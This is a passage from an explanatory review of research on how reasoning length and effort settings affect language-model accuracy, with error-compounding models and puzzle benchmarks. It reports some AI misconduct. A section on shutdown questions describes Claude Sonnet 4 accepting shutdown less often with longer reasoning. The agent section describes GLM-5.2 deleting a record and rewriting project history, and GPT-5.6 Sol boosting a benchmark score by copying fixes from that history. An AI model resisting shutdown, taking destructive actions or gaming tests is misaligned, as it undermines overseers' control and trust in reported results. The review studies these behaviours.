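The requested-budget design addresses most of this objection. The experimenters chose the budget, and each average includes every reply at that budget, however long or confused. Confusion can make individual replies within a budget longer and less accurate, but that alone cannot make average accuracy lower at 16,384 tokens than at 1,024.

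The design can't separate the effect of longer reasoning from the effect of the instruction to produce it. Telling a model to use 16,384 tokens to count two games implies that there is something to find. The researchers partly tested this with a third set of instructions that gave a budget but said the model need not use it all. Claude models still did worse on counting questions at larger budgets, although Opus 4's drop on code distractors was smaller. These instructions still mentioned a large budget, which may have suggested that the question was hard.

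Opus 4's decline on counting is the strongest result in the study because it appears under all three sets of instructions. The decline on logic puzzles is much weaker evidence of harm, since accuracy often rose when the researchers asked for more reasoning. Gema and colleagues offer another explanation for that disagreement, and both explanations fit the data. They read the shortest and longest replies and found that the short ones worked through the clues systematically, while the long ones tested many hypotheses and doubted deductions already made. They suggest that an explicit budget may discourage this aimless exploration.

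### Questions about being shut down

The fifth failure concerns what models say about themselves. The researchers asked 953 two-choice questions, such as whether the model was okay with its developers unplugging it in favor of a better assistant. As reasoning grew longer, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. For o3 it rose from 72% to 76%, and for R1 it stayed at about 71% to 72%.

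Sonnet 4's longer reasoning was more introspective and used more emotional language, but it often included doubts about whether the model's preference for continuing was real or simulated. The questions have no correct answer, so this is a change in stated attitude rather than a loss of accuracy. It was the clearest trend among 15 sets of safety questions, most of which showed little or no consistent change with length, so it is weak evidence about models in general.

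### Where the effect did not appear

Gema and colleagues found no decline on ordinary arithmetic. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on four sets of school-level word problems, one of which includes irrelevant facts, and accuracy barely changed with the requested budget. But the models wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens on these problems, less than on the counting questions, so the test says little about very long reasoning. (Repeated "Waits" did lower a small model's accuracy on one of these sets, GSM8K, but only by stretching its reasoning to many times the natural length.)

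The models seem to go wrong when a distractor looks like something they could calculate with. When the researchers replaced the probabilities and code with remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment, accuracy on the counting questions fell by about 2 points at most.

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) extended the natural-length design to other tests, again with models from 2025. Without distractors, longer replies were less accurate on a test of social bias and a set of hard reasoning puzzles, but more accurate on questions that combine several documents and on a simulated customer-service task. With distractors, which were long passages written to resemble the question without helping to answer it, longer replies were less accurate on every test. Such passages probably make confusion more common too, so the objection to the logic-puzzle result also applies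 here.

Comparing models with reasoning turned on and off avoids the objection. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested whether models ignore stray instructions inside a reference text. Turning reasoning on lowered the scores of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters, and only larger models benefited. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that more reasoning doesn't reliably improve answers to questions that depend on stored knowledge and can make them worse, presumably because a model can't reason its way to a fact it never learned.

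### Effort settings in 2026

Many current models have an effort setting, with levels such as low, high, xhigh and max, which the user chooses before the model starts. Comparing levels on the same tasks shares the main advantage of the requested-budget design, because the level doesn't depend on how an attempt goes. But developers now often train models to use these levels. According to Sun and colleagues, the Chinese company Moonshot trained its model Kimi K3 with a penalty for attempts that exceeded a token budget for each problem. The American company Thinking Machines trained Inkling with an explicit effort value and a penalty for every token. A high setting may therefore work better than a prompt that tells the model to fill 16,384 tokens.

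Sun and colleagues tested eight models on competition mathematics (AIME 2026), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), tasks on a computer's command line (Terminal-Bench) and repairs to real software (SWE-Bench Pro). Five of the models show the pattern:

| Model and highest setting tested | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 96.7 / 99.7 / 99.7 | 91.0 / 92.3 / 93.1 | 76.4 / 85.4 / 82.0 | 59.1 / 61.4 / 59.1 |
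| GPT-5.6 Terra, xhigh | 89.7 / 92.3 / 97.0 | 86.1 / 89.0 / 89.8 | 65.2 / 74.2 / 74.2 | 50.0 / 50.0 / 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, xhigh | 75.7 / 94.7 / 96.7 | 81.8 / 88.9 / 90.0 | 49.4 / 62.9 / 70.8 | 47.7 / 52.3 / 56.8 |
| Kimi K3, max | 65.7 / 89.0 / 90.7 | 84.2 / 91.5 / 94.3 | 77.5 / 80.9 / 73.0 | 54.5 / 52.3 / 70.5 |
| Inkling, max | 77.7 / 93.7 / 94.3 | 65.3 / 84.3 / 87.9 | 31.5 / 36.0 / 37.1 | 25.0 / 45.5 / 54.5 |

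*Accuracy in percent at low, high and the highest setting tested. SWE-Bench Pro is the corrected version described below. The researchers left out max for the GPT-5.6 models because of its price.*

Longer thinking no longer generally lowers accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME) or science questions (GPQA). On each test, at least seven of the eight models got their best or joint best result at the highest setting. The one clear exception was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 97.3% on AIME at high and 95.3% at max, a difference within the margin of error. Guan and colleagues found the largest losses in interrupted chains of older models on GPQA. Newer models may still lose some correct answers there, but they gain more than they lose. When Inkling went from low to medium effort, it solved 21 GPQA questions that it had not solved before and failed all four attempts at 5 that it had.

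More reasoning effort also improved accuracy in at least one test of logic. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on problems built from the relations "in front of" and "behind". On the largest problems, accuracy rose from 85.0% at medium effort to 94.0% at high. On equivalent restatements of the same problems, it rose less, from 61.5% to 65.0%.

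Average scores across many tests also rise with effort, but they change little between the highest settings. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, scored Claude Fable 5.1 at 58 on its index at low effort, 65 at xhigh and 66 at max. The model used 11 times as many tokens at max as at low. On a later version of the index, it scored 50 at xhigh and 49 at max. Artificial Analysis also scored GPT-6 Astra at 43 at low and 57 at max.

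Results are less regular when a model works as an agent, taking many actions in turn. On Terminal-Bench, Kimi K3 solved 72 of 89 tasks at high effort and 65 at max, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at high and 73 at xhigh. On SWE-Bench Pro, GLM-5.2 dropped from 54.5% at high to 43.2% at max, and Claude Sonnet 5 did best at low effort, scoring 56.8% compared with 50.0% at xhigh. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, at high effort rather than max.

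Most of these drops could be due to chance. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task once per setting, and the margins of error overlap in every case from their study. In a separate check with four runs per task, models failed at high effort on tasks they had solved at low effort about as often as chance would predict. The scoring may also penalize high effort for reasons unrelated to reasoning quality, because Terminal-Bench has time limits and SWE-Bench Pro counts a run that costs more than $5 as a failure. However, higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a large comparison of agents that Sun and colleagues cite.

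Some agents fail by doing too much. In one task, GLM-5.2 had to remove sensitive data from a software project. At max effort, it checked its work more than it did at a lower setting, but it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record it should have kept. The lower-effort run passed.

Higher reasoning effort can also raise a model's score without improving its reasoning. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, the project's history sometimes contained the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh effort, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3% between those settings. In a corrected version without that history, it scored 59.1% at both settings.

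How an agent keeps its earlier reasoning can matter more than the effort setting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on a set of interactive puzzles, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at max when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. When the system preserved its reasoning between requests, Astra scored 98.0% at low, 99.9% at high and 98.6% at max.

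On some tasks, more effort barely changes accuracy. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested whether models can identify which meaning a word has in a sentence. GPT-5.5 improved only from 95.0% to 95.6% between low and xhigh effort, and Grok 4.3 fell from 93.1% to 92.9%. The small GPT-5 Nano, which had more room to improve, gained 7 points. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) also found a plateau, on visual tasks where current models score very low. GPT-5.5 rose from 2.4% without reasoning to 10.6% at xhigh, at almost a hundred times the cost, and Claude Fable 5 didn't improve at all. More reasoning could not make up for the models' failure to extract the right details from the image.

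The clearest remaining drop in accuracy is also on images. *CaveBench* (2026) asks models to draw conclusions about physical systems from pictures. On the same 200 questions, Google's Gemini got 31 right (15.5%) at low effort and 16 (8.0%) at high effort. Sol's accuracy rose from 59.5% to 74.0%, but the change varied by apparatus. It rose from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums and fell from 70% to 50% on stress patterns in loaded materials, with only ten trials of each. The paper suggests that at higher effort, a model may attend to more details of an image without necessarily reading them correctly, and then base later reasoning on its misreadings.

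## Must small errors add up to failure in a long chain?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that accumulating errors doom any system that writes its answers one token after another.

### LeCun's argument

The slides of LeCun's *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, picture all possible token sequences as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

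P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

The probability of a correct answer falls exponentially with length. If the per-token error rate e is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens is correct 0.004% of the time. Training can make e smaller, but unless e reaches zero, the probability still approaches zero as answers get longer. LeCun concludes that only a major redesign could fix the problem. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he still held that large language models are not the future of AI.

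The algebra is correct, so any dispute has to be about the assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three:

- The chance of an error is the same at every token.
- Errors are independent, so one error makes another neither more nor less likely.
- Errors are permanent, so nothing the model writes later can repair them.

LeCun acknowledges the second. A later version of the slide, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, adds "assuming independence of errors". LeCun also called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

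### The horizon formula

The same reasoning applies to steps, such as single calculations or deductions. Suppose each step is right with probability p, given that the earlier ones were right, and that errors are permanent. The chance of H flawless steps in a row is p multiplied by itself H times. Setting this equal to a target s and solving for H gives the horizon length:

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

For a 50% chance of a flawless run, the limit is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and about 693 at p = 0.999. Raising the target to 90% reduces the limit at p = 0.999 to about 105 steps.

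When errors are rare, H is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Small gains in accuracy per step therefore produce large gains in the horizon. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times as long.

### Uneven and linked errors

Real error rates vary from problem to problem, and this alone can make success on long chains much more common than the formula predicts. Suppose a model's error rate per step is 0.0001 on half its problems and 0.0019 on the other half, for an average of 0.001. After 10,000 steps, it will be right on 37% of the first half and almost none of the second, which is 18% overall. If the rate were 0.001 on every problem, it would be right on only 0.005%.

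Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that error rates are also uneven within a text. Most tokens only continue a phrase or repeat something already established, and a model rarely gets them wrong. The paper cites a measurement in which about 9% of tokens in natural text depended on distant context. It calls these key tokens and gives them their own error rate. For n tokens, k of them key:

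P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_other)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If the error rate on key tokens, e_key, is 0.001 and the other tokens are never wrong, a 10,000-token text with 900 key tokens is correct 41% of the time.

The paper also suggests that the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the total number, n, and may even stop growing, in which case reliability would stop falling. Its evidence doesn't establish this. If 9% of tokens are key at every length, k grows in proportion to n, and reliability still declines exponentially, only more slowly. In a deep calculation such as repeated squaring, every step is a key step. The paper describes its framework as a synthesis rather than a derivation, and says that nobody has yet measured the framework's quantities together on one benchmark.

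Dependence between errors can also make results worse than LeCun's formula predicts. A language model is first trained on text written by people, but in use it reads its own text, including its mistakes, so it ends up in situations it never saw in training. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured this effect in text generation and found that errors accumulate, which by its definition means that total error grows faster than linearly with length. Reasoning models may suffer from a similar effect, called self-conditioning, in which earlier mistakes in the model's context lead to more mistakes.

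### Fewer, larger steps

If every step adds a chance of failure, a model might do better to take fewer steps, but then each one has to accomplish more. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, turn this trade-off into a formula. A problem consists of T operations, such as additions, which the model divides evenly among N steps. At each step, it can go wrong in two ways. It may choose the wrong thing to work out next, with probability T/C, where C is the difficulty of the hardest problems its training prepared it for. Or it may work out the right thing incorrectly, with probability T/(NM), where M is the model's ability. With α as a constant, accuracy is

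A(N) = α × [(1 − T/C) × (1 − T/(NM))]ᴺ

For a problem with 1,000 operations, with α = 1, M = 2,000 and C = 1,000,000, a model that does everything in one step is right 50% of the time. With 12 steps it is right 59% of the time, with 100 steps 55%, and with 500 steps 37%. Splitting the work helps at first because each step becomes easier. But at each step the model also has a 1-in-1,000 risk of choosing the wrong next step, and beyond about 12 steps that risk outweighs the gain. The best number of steps rises to about 16 if the problem has twice as many operations, and falls to about 6 if the model has twice the ability. Wu and colleagues prove that, throughout their mathematical model, the best number of steps rises with the difficulty of the problem and falls with the ability of the language model.

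Their cleanest evidence comes from small GPT-2 models they trained to add up long sums with a prescribed number of additions per step. On sums with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. Because the researchers set the number of steps, the decline can't be due to models writing more when they are confused. The researchers also tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on 30 hard competition problems, collecting 60 solutions of varied length to each. The best length fell from 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 4 for the 72-billion-parameter model. This comparison groups solutions by the number of steps the model wrote, so it may suffer from the selection problem described earlier.

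Other work supports the general pattern. *Critical Thinking* (2025) found that accuracy peaks at a certain length across ten logic and state-tracking tasks and a range of models. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning led models toward longer chains on harder problems, and more capable models toward shorter ones.

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, derive a best length differently. They treat each step as a choice among m options and argue that the chance of a wrong choice grows as m to the power 2/d, where d is roughly the number of independent ways in which the model's input can vary. Splitting one huge choice into several smaller ones can then reduce the total error, which is smallest when each step has exp(d/2) options, or about 4.5 if d is 3. They dispute the idea that a long chain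 marks a difficult problem, because the benefit of reasoning in their model depends only on d and the number of possible answers. The best number of steps still grows, but only as the logarithm of the number of possible answers.

Neither model accounts for the repair of errors. Wu and colleagues don't model reflection, checking or backtracking separately, but treat them as further ways of dividing up a task. In their formula, an extra step can never remove an earlier error. The formula therefore suits a straight calculation better than a reasoning model's long chain, much of which may be checking.

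### What repair changes

LeCun's third assumption is the weakest, because a model can correct an early error later in its output. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) restates the assumption, arguing that a model can't roll back an early error by itself, but a model can correct an error without rolling it back. Sawtell-Rickson gave a small Llama 3 model a sentence that began by naming Mark Zuckerberg as the CEO of Apple. The model continued with "Wait, no that's not true" and named Facebook instead. On other attempts it went along with the mistake.

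In Miranda's simple alternative to LeCun's formula, a chain moves back and forth between two states, on track and off track. Suppose a model makes an error with probability 0.001 per step and, when off track, recovers with probability 0.05 per step. It will be off track about 2% of the time, because an error occurs every 1,000 steps on average and lasts about 20 steps. The chance of being on track settles at about 98%, whether the chain has 10,000 steps or 10 million.

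This is too optimistic, because a model will probably never notice some of its errors. Suppose it never notices 5% of them and repairs the rest at the same rate of 5% per step. An unnoticed error then occurs with probability 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 per step. The chance of no such error is about 61% after 10,000 steps and under 1% after 100,000.

| Steps | No repair | 5% of errors never noticed | 0.5% never noticed |
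|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 61% | 95% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 0.7% | 61% |

*Chance that no permanent error has occurred, with an error rate of 0.001 per step.*

Repair keeps the exponential form of LeCun's formula but replaces the rate of all errors with the much lower rate of unnoticed ones, which extends the horizon from 693 steps to about 13,900. Faster repairs would add very little, since the model already spends only 2% of its time off track. But cutting the unnoticed share of errors from 5% to 0.5% would lengthen the horizon another tenfold.

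Checks can also introduce errors. If a model wrongly rejects one correct step in 1,000, and 5% of those rejections leave a mistake it never notices, the rate of unnoticed errors doubles and the horizon halves.

### Do models notice their own mistakes?

Researchers have tested this by inserting mistakes into a model's reasoning. Zhou, Rong and Lin found that a small reasoning model recovered from nearly all the false claims they inserted, but most of the problems were easy for it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, compared easier and harder tests. They took questions that Google's Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The model then reached a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on the school-level problems of GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard,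 a set of difficult reasoning tasks. On the multi-step arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard, changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time.

The figure for GSM8K is low mainly because Gemma didn't need the altered step. In 94.5% of the continuations, it ignored the step and still got the answer right, while it explicitly corrected the step in only 1.6%. In a long serial calculation, the model needs the earlier results to work out the answer, so a wrong result is much harder to bypass. Training on long reasoning seems to help, since a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning let fewer planted errors through.

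Planted errors may also be easier to notice than natural ones. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest, Qwen3-4B, corrected the error during its reasoning in 42.7% of GSM8K problems and 81.9% of MATH-500 problems. The other three, all trained on R1's reasoning, rarely did so on GSM8K, but in 55% to 78% of cases they left the error in their reasoning and still gave the right final answer.

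When these models reached a wrong conclusion without any interference, the paper's figures imply that they corrected it in the final answer in only 0% to 11% of cases, depending on the model and test. These figures leave out mistakes that a model caught earlier in its reasoning, since those chains ended with the right conclusion. Still, the contrast with inserted errors makes sense, because a model would seldom write 3 + 4 = 6 by itself and can detect that error more easily than its own mistakes, which it treated as correct when it made them.

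Failed chains give a similar impression, but they show only that some errors are very hard to escape, not how common those errors are. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took Qwen3-4B's failed attempts at AIME 2026 problems, cut each at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 new continuations from every cut. In the examples it shows, the model often succeeded from the early cuts, but at some point its success rate dropped sharply and stayed low, as it would after an unnoticed error. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) also found that early errors typically carried through to the end. But both studies looked at chains that had ended wrong, which leaves out every chain in which the model made an error and fixed it.

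Noticing an error and correcting it are separate abilities. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested them separately on three older models, using the wrong solutions each produced on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems:

| Model | Wrong solutions | Noticed | Corrected when asked to check | Corrected with the model's own guess at the location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |
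| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |

The figures for noticing errors are hard to interpret because the test included only wrong solutions, so a model that labeled every solution wrong would have scored 100%. Li concludes that pointing to the error hurt all three models, but DeepSeek corrected 8 solutions when the error was pointed out and 5 when it wasn't.

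Li also observes that the most accurate model corrected the smallest share of its errors. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer arithmetic slips, so more of their remaining errors are misread problems and faulty logic, which are harder to fix. The difference could easily be chance, since DeepSeek made only 30 errors. If the idea is right, though, a model's horizon will grow by a smaller factor than its error rate falls. For example, a model that makes a tenth as many errors but leaves twice the share of them uncorrected has a horizon only five times as long.

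Small models seem to fail to correct their errors mainly because they don't notice them. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) drew that conclusion from 15,200 chains by four open models, none of them trained specifically for long reasoning. Even when the researchers told a model where its error was, it solved fewer than 40% of the problems. *AhaPro* (2026) summarizes earlier work with similar results. Without outside feedback, models corrected themselves unreliably and sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones, but knowing where an error was helped.

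On some tasks, reasoning models recover from errors more often than ordinary models. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) looked at chains that contained at least one detected failure. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, reasoning models still reached the right answer two to three times as often as ordinary models. But on one of these tests, a set of visual puzzles, they did so only 23.0% of the time, and on LogiQA2, a logic test, ordinary models recovered more often.

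Agents face an additional difficulty because some of their actions can't be undone. *SecondChance* (2026) tested whether 12 models could recover from errors in tasks that use software tools. Among errors with a known fix in two of its test sets, the best model recovered from 54% when it had a plan to follow, and six models recovered from fewer than 10%. Without a plan, nine of the 12 corrected none. The researchers examined 30 runs more closely. In nine, they could identify when the error became impossible to fix, and each time it was at the mistaken action itself. In 14 others, the error was still fixable at the end. Errors in written reasoning are easier to recover from, since a model can return to any earlier step if it realizes that it should.

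The worked example depends on the rate of unnoticed errors in the long chains of leading models, but these studies don't measure that rate. Most of them tested small or old models on short problems. Their results contradict the assumption that errors are permanent, but also show that a model's checks miss many of its mistakes.

### Reliable results from unreliable parts

Designers of early computers had a similar problem, because their machines contained thousands of parts that could fail. John von Neumann showed in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956) that such a machine can compute reliably, however long the computation, if its parts fail rarely enough and it has enough redundancy.

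The simplest form of redundancy is to run three copies of each part and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. Three copies that are each wrong 1% of the time produce a wrong majority only 0.03% of the time. But the part that takes the vote is unreliable too. If it gives the opposite of the true majority with probability ε, the chance of error after the vote is

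η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε) × (3η² − 2η³)

Suppose ε is 0.1% and the machine votes again after every stage. If only the voting parts introduce new errors, the error rate settles at about 0.1% instead of growing from stage to stage. This works only if ε is below one sixth. Above that, each vote adds more errors than it removes, and the error rate rises toward 50%. The limit is lower when the parts also have to do calculations between votes.

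To make the whole result reliable, von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal. The chance that most wires in a bundle are wrong falls very quickly as the bundle gets larger, so a much longer computation needs only slightly larger bundles.

Von Neumann's method works only if the checks come often enough to stop errors from spreading and are accurate enough to remove more errors than they add. The copies must also fail independently. If all the copies make the same mistake, voting can't remove it, however many copies there are. Suppose each copy is wrong on 1% of steps, and one in twenty of those errors is common to all copies. Then 0.05% of steps will still come out wrong however many copies vote, and the horizon will be at most about 1,400 steps. These shared errors limit the horizon just as the unnoticed errors did in the earlier example.

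A model that rereads its own reasoning is not an independent check, because it has the same parameters and gaps in knowledge as when it made the mistake, and it is reading the text that misled it. Separate attempts at the same problem at least avoid the shared text. Arbuzov and colleagues cite work in which taking a majority vote over many attempts raised accuracy on GSM8K by 17.9 percentage points. They also cite evidence that reasoning slips vary between attempts, while errors caused by missing knowledge tend to recur in all of them, so voting helps much more with reasoning slips.

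Checks from outside the model can be more independent. Miranda's example is Lean, a program that checks formal proofs by fixed rules. When Lean rejects a step, the model can go back and try another, and there is no reason to expect Lean to miss the same errors as the model. But the model has to express its reasoning formally, and Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem.

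## How many steps can models carry out without a mistake?

Puzzles with long solutions show how far a model gets before its first mistake, because a simple program can check every move. Researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on four such puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Once the puzzles passed a certain size, the models solved none of them.

### Apple's puzzles

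The best-known of the four is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. It takes 31 moves for 5 disks, 255 for 8 and 1,023 for 10.

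In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap places along a row with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, with rules about who may be together. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues ran 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks.

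The models' reasoning grew longer as the puzzles grew, then became shorter near the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though most attempts were far below the token limit. This drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the prompt included a complete solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models still failed at about the same sizes. The paper suggests that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

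### Knowing a method and carrying it out

The most prominent reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Anthropic's Claude Opus largely wrote. It points out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. It also argues that models cut long answers short on purpose. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long" but that the pattern continued.

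Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one, in under 5,000 tokens. The number of trials was small, and the puzzle is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have reproduced the program from their training data. Still, a model that can write the program can state the method, so its failure to list the moves must have another cause.

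Apple's revised paper dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. It rejects the explanation that the models failed because of limits on output length. By Lawsen's own estimate of 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and the models failed well before 12 disks. Their first wrong move came after about 40 of the 255 moves for 8 disks and within about the first 100 of the 1,023 moves for 10. Deliberate shortening may explain why the models wrote less on large puzzles, but it doesn't explain the wrong moves, because a model that only stopped early would have listed correct moves up to that point.

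Small errors that add up explain the collapse in Tower of Hanoi accuracy fairly well. If a model gets 1% of moves wrong and never corrects them, its chance of a flawless solution is 73% for 5 disks, 28% for 7, 8% for 8 and 0.003% for 10. The collapse looks sudden because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. At this error rate, the first mistake typically comes within the first 100 moves, however long the full solution is, so an early mistake does not show that the model failed to understand the puzzle. However, a constant error rate does not explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10.

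*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models for only the first moves of a 10-disk solution and varying how many moves they had to give. The disks had random labels so that a memorized solution would be useless. Accuracy collapsed as in Apple's study, and the decline fitted a formula for how small random errors accumulate.

Newer models still fail on puzzles that are large enough. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues report sharp drops in accuracy on nine kinds of puzzle for models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They argue that a sharp drop is evidence of pattern matching because accuracy would decline gradually with real algorithmic reasoning. But accumulating errors, which they also describe, produce a sharp drop by themselves when each increase in puzzle size doubles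 the number of steps.

### A task with nothing to plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). Its task supplies both the plan and all the necessary facts. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn of a conversation, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the first two words are "table" (34) and "river" (−12), the correct answers are 34 and then 22.

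The first experiment used seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without any written reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. As the horizon formula predicts, larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although the task requires almost no knowledge and a single step was easy for both.

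The formula assumes a constant error rate, but the models' error rates rose as the conversation went on. Carrying old mistakes forward does not by itself explain the rise, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The rising error rate could have two causes. Models may become less accurate as the context window holds more text, whatever the text contains. Or they may make more mistakes because the context contains their earlier ones, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

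To separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of a model's own earlier mistakes (self-conditioning), the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and controlled how many were wrong. When every earlier answer was correct, any loss of accuracy by turn 100 had to come from the length of the conversation. The smaller models did lose accuracy, while models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still almost perfect at turn 100. When the researchers planted wrong answers, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even in the largest models, and it fell more as they planted more.

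The researchers suggest that self-conditioning comes from language models first learning to predict the most likely continuation of a text. After a long record of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation. Asking models to check their earlier work gave mixed results, partly because the checks used up the context window and contained errors of their own. Showing the model only the most recent turns helped more. This works for a running total because the model needs only the latest value, but many tasks depend on earlier information.

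The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models had thinking turned on. They were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. First, reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the answer right, not for continuing the text plausibly. Second, the setup deleted the thinking from earlier turns, so the model started fresh on each turn, and its reasoning did not refer back to its old answers.

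The experiment inserted errors into the finished answers of earlier turns. In one long chain of thought, a model's earlier working stays in context, and the model usually has to build on it, so self-conditioning could still occur.

On harder problems, thinking does not fully protect a model from mistakes in its context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check these drafts and asked for a new solution. On 21 problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, a single wrong draft reduced the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, from 58.6% to 20.5%. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 84.8%, and Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 99.4%.

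Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy. In the Game of 24, where the player must make 24 from four numbers, the new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written from scratch were. Thinking probably worked better in the running-sum task because each turn was easy. On a hard problem, a model is less likely to reject a plausible but mistaken approach.

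*Pigeonholing* (2026) found a similar effect in seven open models on GPQA Diamond science questions. After the models saw mistakes in the conversation, more than 75% of their wrong answers repeated one of them. Picking at random among the three wrong options would match a single earlier mistake only a third of the time, although a model might have made some of the more tempting mistakes anyway.

### How far models get in one reply

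Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps a model could execute in one reply. They gave it a list of words all at once and searched for the longest list whose total it got right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. With it, the best models of 2025 handled hundreds or thousands:

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Error rate per step implied by the horizon formula |
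|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
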